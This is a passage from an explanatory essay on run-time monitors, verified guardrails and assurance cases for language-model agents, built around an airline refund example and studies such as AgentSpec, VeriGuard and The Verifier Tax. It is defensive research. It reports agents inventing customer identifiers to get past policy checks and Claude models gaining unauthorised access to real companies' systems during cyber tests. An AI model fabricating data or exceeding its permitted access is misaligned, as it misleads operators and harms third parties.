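| The airport link is down. | The airport sends a message every five minutes, and refunds stop if one is missing. | refuted |
| Gate staff scan the wrong boarding pass. | Past audits found this to be rare, and a person reviews refunds above $500. | accepted as a small risk |
| Someone else has taken over the customer's account. | None yet. | open |

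The table combines two views from earlier sections. Bloomfield and Rushby want each step of the main argument to be deductive wherever possible, with its conditions stated, as defenders of classical proof would. The concept of defeaters comes from Pollock. An accepted case should be *indefeasible*, meaning that the assessors are confident no realistic new information would change their decision.

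No proof can establish this, because it is a claim about information that nobody has yet. The qualification problem applies to lists of defeaters as much as to lists of conditions. Developers also tend to look for reasons why their own system is safe, and recording defeaters is partly meant to make them look for reasons why it isn't. An outsider who reads the airline's table can see that nobody has considered a bank taking the money back, which would be hard to notice in a proof that never mentions banks.

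The case also records the reasons for each answer, so if the airport changes its software and stops sending the five-minute messages, the airline can find the row that depended on them.

### Run-time rules for language-model agents

Developers of language-model agents have borrowed the monitor, but mostly without the verified model behind it. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a small language in which each rule has three parts:

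- a *trigger*, such as the agent being about to transfer money;
- a *check*, such as the recipient not being a family member;
- an *enforcement*, which can stop the agent, ask the user, carry out some other action, or make the model reconsider.

The system enforces rules but does not prove anything about them. Evaluating a rule takes a few milliseconds, while the agents' runs take ten seconds or more.

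Wang and colleagues first tested rules they had written by hand from descriptions of the risks. Without the rules, a household robot carried out 78.57% of the instructions likely to break something and 28.57% of those that could start a fire. With the rules, it carried out no instructions from any of ten dangerous categories, and it completed 54.26% of the safe tasks, down from 58.62%. In eight traffic scenarios, a self-driving system with rules obeyed the law every time.

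The headline result for an agent that writes and runs code is that the rules catch over 90% of unsafe executions. The counts by category add up to 333 flagged programs out of the 422 that the agent tried to run, or 79%. The share rises to 91% without two categories in which the programs turned out not to contain the flaw in question. The researchers, acting as the user, then judged 58 of the flagged programs harmless and let them run.

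Every rule is incomplete, but the way a rule is written determines what happens in a case nobody foresaw. One rule lets the robot pour liquid only onto things listed as safe to get wet, such as houseplants, so it won't pour onto an object nobody thought to list. When the researchers had a language model, OpenAI's o1, write the rules, one rule protected only the system files named in its examples and left similar files unprotected. Another failed to recognise that a kettle full of wine is unsafe to heat. A third banned all pouring, even onto houseplants. The generated rules caught 87.26% of the risky code and prevented five of the eight traffic violations.

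### Verified policy code

*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) adds a proof. A user describes a restriction in English, and a language model writes both a Python function that decides whether an action is allowed and a set of formal conditions on that function. Another step looks for ambiguities and asks the user about them, or picks the most plausible reading if no user is available. After automatic tests, a program verifier called Nagini tries to prove that whenever the function starts in a state that meets the *preconditions*, it ends in one that meets the *postconditions*. If the proof fails, the error goes back to the language model, which tries again.

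For the airline, the function's inputs might be the hours since booking and whether the customer has flown. The postcondition could be that the function never returns "allow" when the second input is "yes". Nagini would check this for all possible inputs, which testing cannot do.

At run time, however, a language model reads the agent's data and fills in the inputs. If it misreads a confused conversation and enters "no" for a customer who has flown, the verified function follows its rules and allows the refund. So A includes the accuracy of this reading as well as the accuracy of the record. G is only as good as the conditions the first model wrote, and Miculicich and colleagues say users must check by hand whether these reflect what they meant.

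They tested the system on attacks that try to make an agent misuse its tools. The table gives averages over four kinds of attack:

| Model | Attacks that succeed, no defence | Attacks that succeed, either defence | Tasks completed, unverified guardrail | Tasks completed, VeriGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.9% | 0% | 40.2% | 63.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.1% | 0% | 51.5% | 67.3% |
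| GPT-4.1 | 63.7% | 0% | 44.6% | 57.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.9% | 0% | 68.3% | 85.1% |

The guardrail is a language model that receives the same information and judges whether an action complies. It also stopped every attack, so the zero attack success rates aren't evidence that the proof was what stopped them. In the paper's breakdown by component, attack success had also reached zero before the formal verification step.

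VeriGuard completes more tasks than the guardrail, but much of the improvement may come from telling the agent which policy it broke rather than from the proof. In tests with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the agent completed 38.1% of tasks when VeriGuard responded to a violation by blocking the action, and 44.6% when it halted only the offending tool call. Both are close to the guardrail's 40.2%. Completion reached 63.3% when VeriGuard halted the call and also told the agent which policy it had broken, so that the agent could make a new plan.

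The proof still assures an auditor that the function has no forgotten branch that allows a flown ticket on any input, which these scores don't measure. For the guardrail, the auditor knows only that it gave the right answers in the test.

### Blocked actions and finished tasks

G can also be true of an agent that is of little use. A gate that blocks every call satisfies "no flown ticket gets a refund", but it also prevents the agent from doing anything for the airline's customers. Dantas and colleagues report in their review that blocking 94% of unsafe actions left fewer than 5% of tasks completed both safely and correctly in most settings. They give this result their lowest certainty rating because only one study supports it.

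That study is by Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*. They ran two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on the airline and retail tasks of τ-bench, the predecessor of *τ²-Bench*, for 2,970 runs in all. In one design the model acted alone. In another, the same model also planned and then checked each proposed action against the policy. A rejected action went back for revision, up to three times. (After a third rejection the system let the action through, but that happened in only 28 runs.)

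| | Correct: acting alone | Correct: with policy check | Safe and correct: acting alone | Safe and correct: with policy check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% |

The 94% figure is the share of bad proposals the check caught from one model in one domain, GPT-OSS-20B in retail. Safe completion there was 0.0% without the check and 0.6% with it. Blocking therefore didn't cause the low completion rate, though the review's summary could give that impression. These models hardly ever completed a task safely even without the check, and in three of the four rows the check slightly raised the rate of safe completion.

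Most of the retail violations were invented identifiers. In one run, a customer was reluctant to give personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the system accepted it. An automatic audit found fabricated data in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail runs. That rate is hard to reconcile with a check that catches 94% of bad proposals, unless the check missed most of the invented identifiers and the 94% figure excludes them. Sah and colleagues note that it is hard to tell where an identifier came from using a checker that only reads text.

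One proposal is a gate that rejects any identifier the agent didn't obtain from an earlier tool call. This is a good use of a monitor because a program can check exactly whether an identifier appears in the log. The gate would also need to accept details supplied by the customer, since otherwise customers couldn't identify themselves.

Much stronger models also have trouble establishing what they need to know before they act. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) defines an action as supported if the agent has established every required condition before taking it, and scores a case as failed if any required part is missing. The best configuration, a model listed as Claude-5 running in Claude Code, succeeded in 67.2% of cases. It scored 97.7% on the one group of cases scored only on the final decision, and between 60.3% and 65.9% on the four groups also scored on how the agent reached it. Sah and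 colleagues used different tasks, so the scores don't measure progress between the two studies.

### Two hundred actions

A guarantee for each action is weaker than it sounds when an agent takes many. Suppose that the unstated circumstances hold at any given action with probability 0.99, independently of the other actions. The probability that they hold throughout 200 actions is

0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13

If the circumstances a proof assumes hold with probability 0.999 for each action, rather than 0.99, and failures are independent, the probability that they hold throughout a series of 200 actions is about 0.82. To raise that probability to 0.99, the circumstances would have to fail only about once in 20,000 actions.

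Independence is a strong assumption, because an airport link that goes down affects every refund until somebody repairs it. If the link is down on one day in a hundred and all 200 actions fall on the same day, the probability that all of them are sound is 0.99, rather than the 0.13 that independence would give. The airline's losses are then concentrated on that one day in a hundred. Failures can also be spread more evenly than they would be by chance. If exactly one record in every hundred is wrong, and the agent works through 200 records in order, it is certain to meet a wrong one.

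At 0.999, the airline doesn't need the assumption. However the failures are related, the probability that at least one of 200 actions goes wrong is at most the sum of the separate probabilities, 200 × 0.001 = 0.2. The circumstances therefore hold throughout with a probability of at least 0.8. At 0.99, the sum is 2, which gives no guarantee.

A dishonest customer who discovers that refunds go through while the link is down will ask for them then, so the failure rate in normal use is a poor guide to the rate under attack.

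An assumption about the set-up can also be wrong from the start. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in three incidents a Claude model reached the internet from within, or while interacting with, a third-party test environment and gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. bne IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* (2026) reports that the company blamed a "configuration error". Any permission the models had to attack test targets therefore depended on isolation that did not exist.

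### What a monitor can notice

A monitor can check some of the airline's ten conditions for a correct refund, from the discussion of the qualification problem, using data it already has. For example, it can compute whether the clocks changed during the 24 hours. It can check others if the airline builds a signal for them. The five-minute message does this for the boarding data, and a lock on the booking prevents two people from refunding the same ticket at once. Like the refund machine's lamp, each signal has to be trusted. The five-minute message, for example, must come from the system that sends the boarding data, because a separate machine could keep running when that system fails.

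Some conditions are easy to state, but the monitor has no data to check them. The airline can write "no court has frozen her assets" in its policy, and a compiler can turn it into a rule. But without a source of court orders, the monitor has to treat the condition as met for every customer or for none.

A monitor can't check for a circumstance that nobody has represented, but it can sometimes detect the effects, as with the rain. This works when the circumstance changes a number that the model predicts. The airline could compare the crew's count of passengers on each flight with the number of tickets recorded as flown. A mismatch would reveal a problem, whether a failed link, a broken scanner or something nobody has thought of, and the airline could suspend refunds for that flight while it investigates. A list of known faults would miss a cause that isn't on it, so the airline would do well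 to use both the list and the comparison.

The count would miss a boarding pass scanned under another passenger's name, because the totals would still agree. It would also miss a thief's request made from a customer's account, because the request looks like any other. If the police want a suspected thief to be paid, the rules give the wrong answer even though all the readings are accurate. An employee or a language model that understands the request must still get past the gate to act on it, and the proof about the gate does not cover what happens then.
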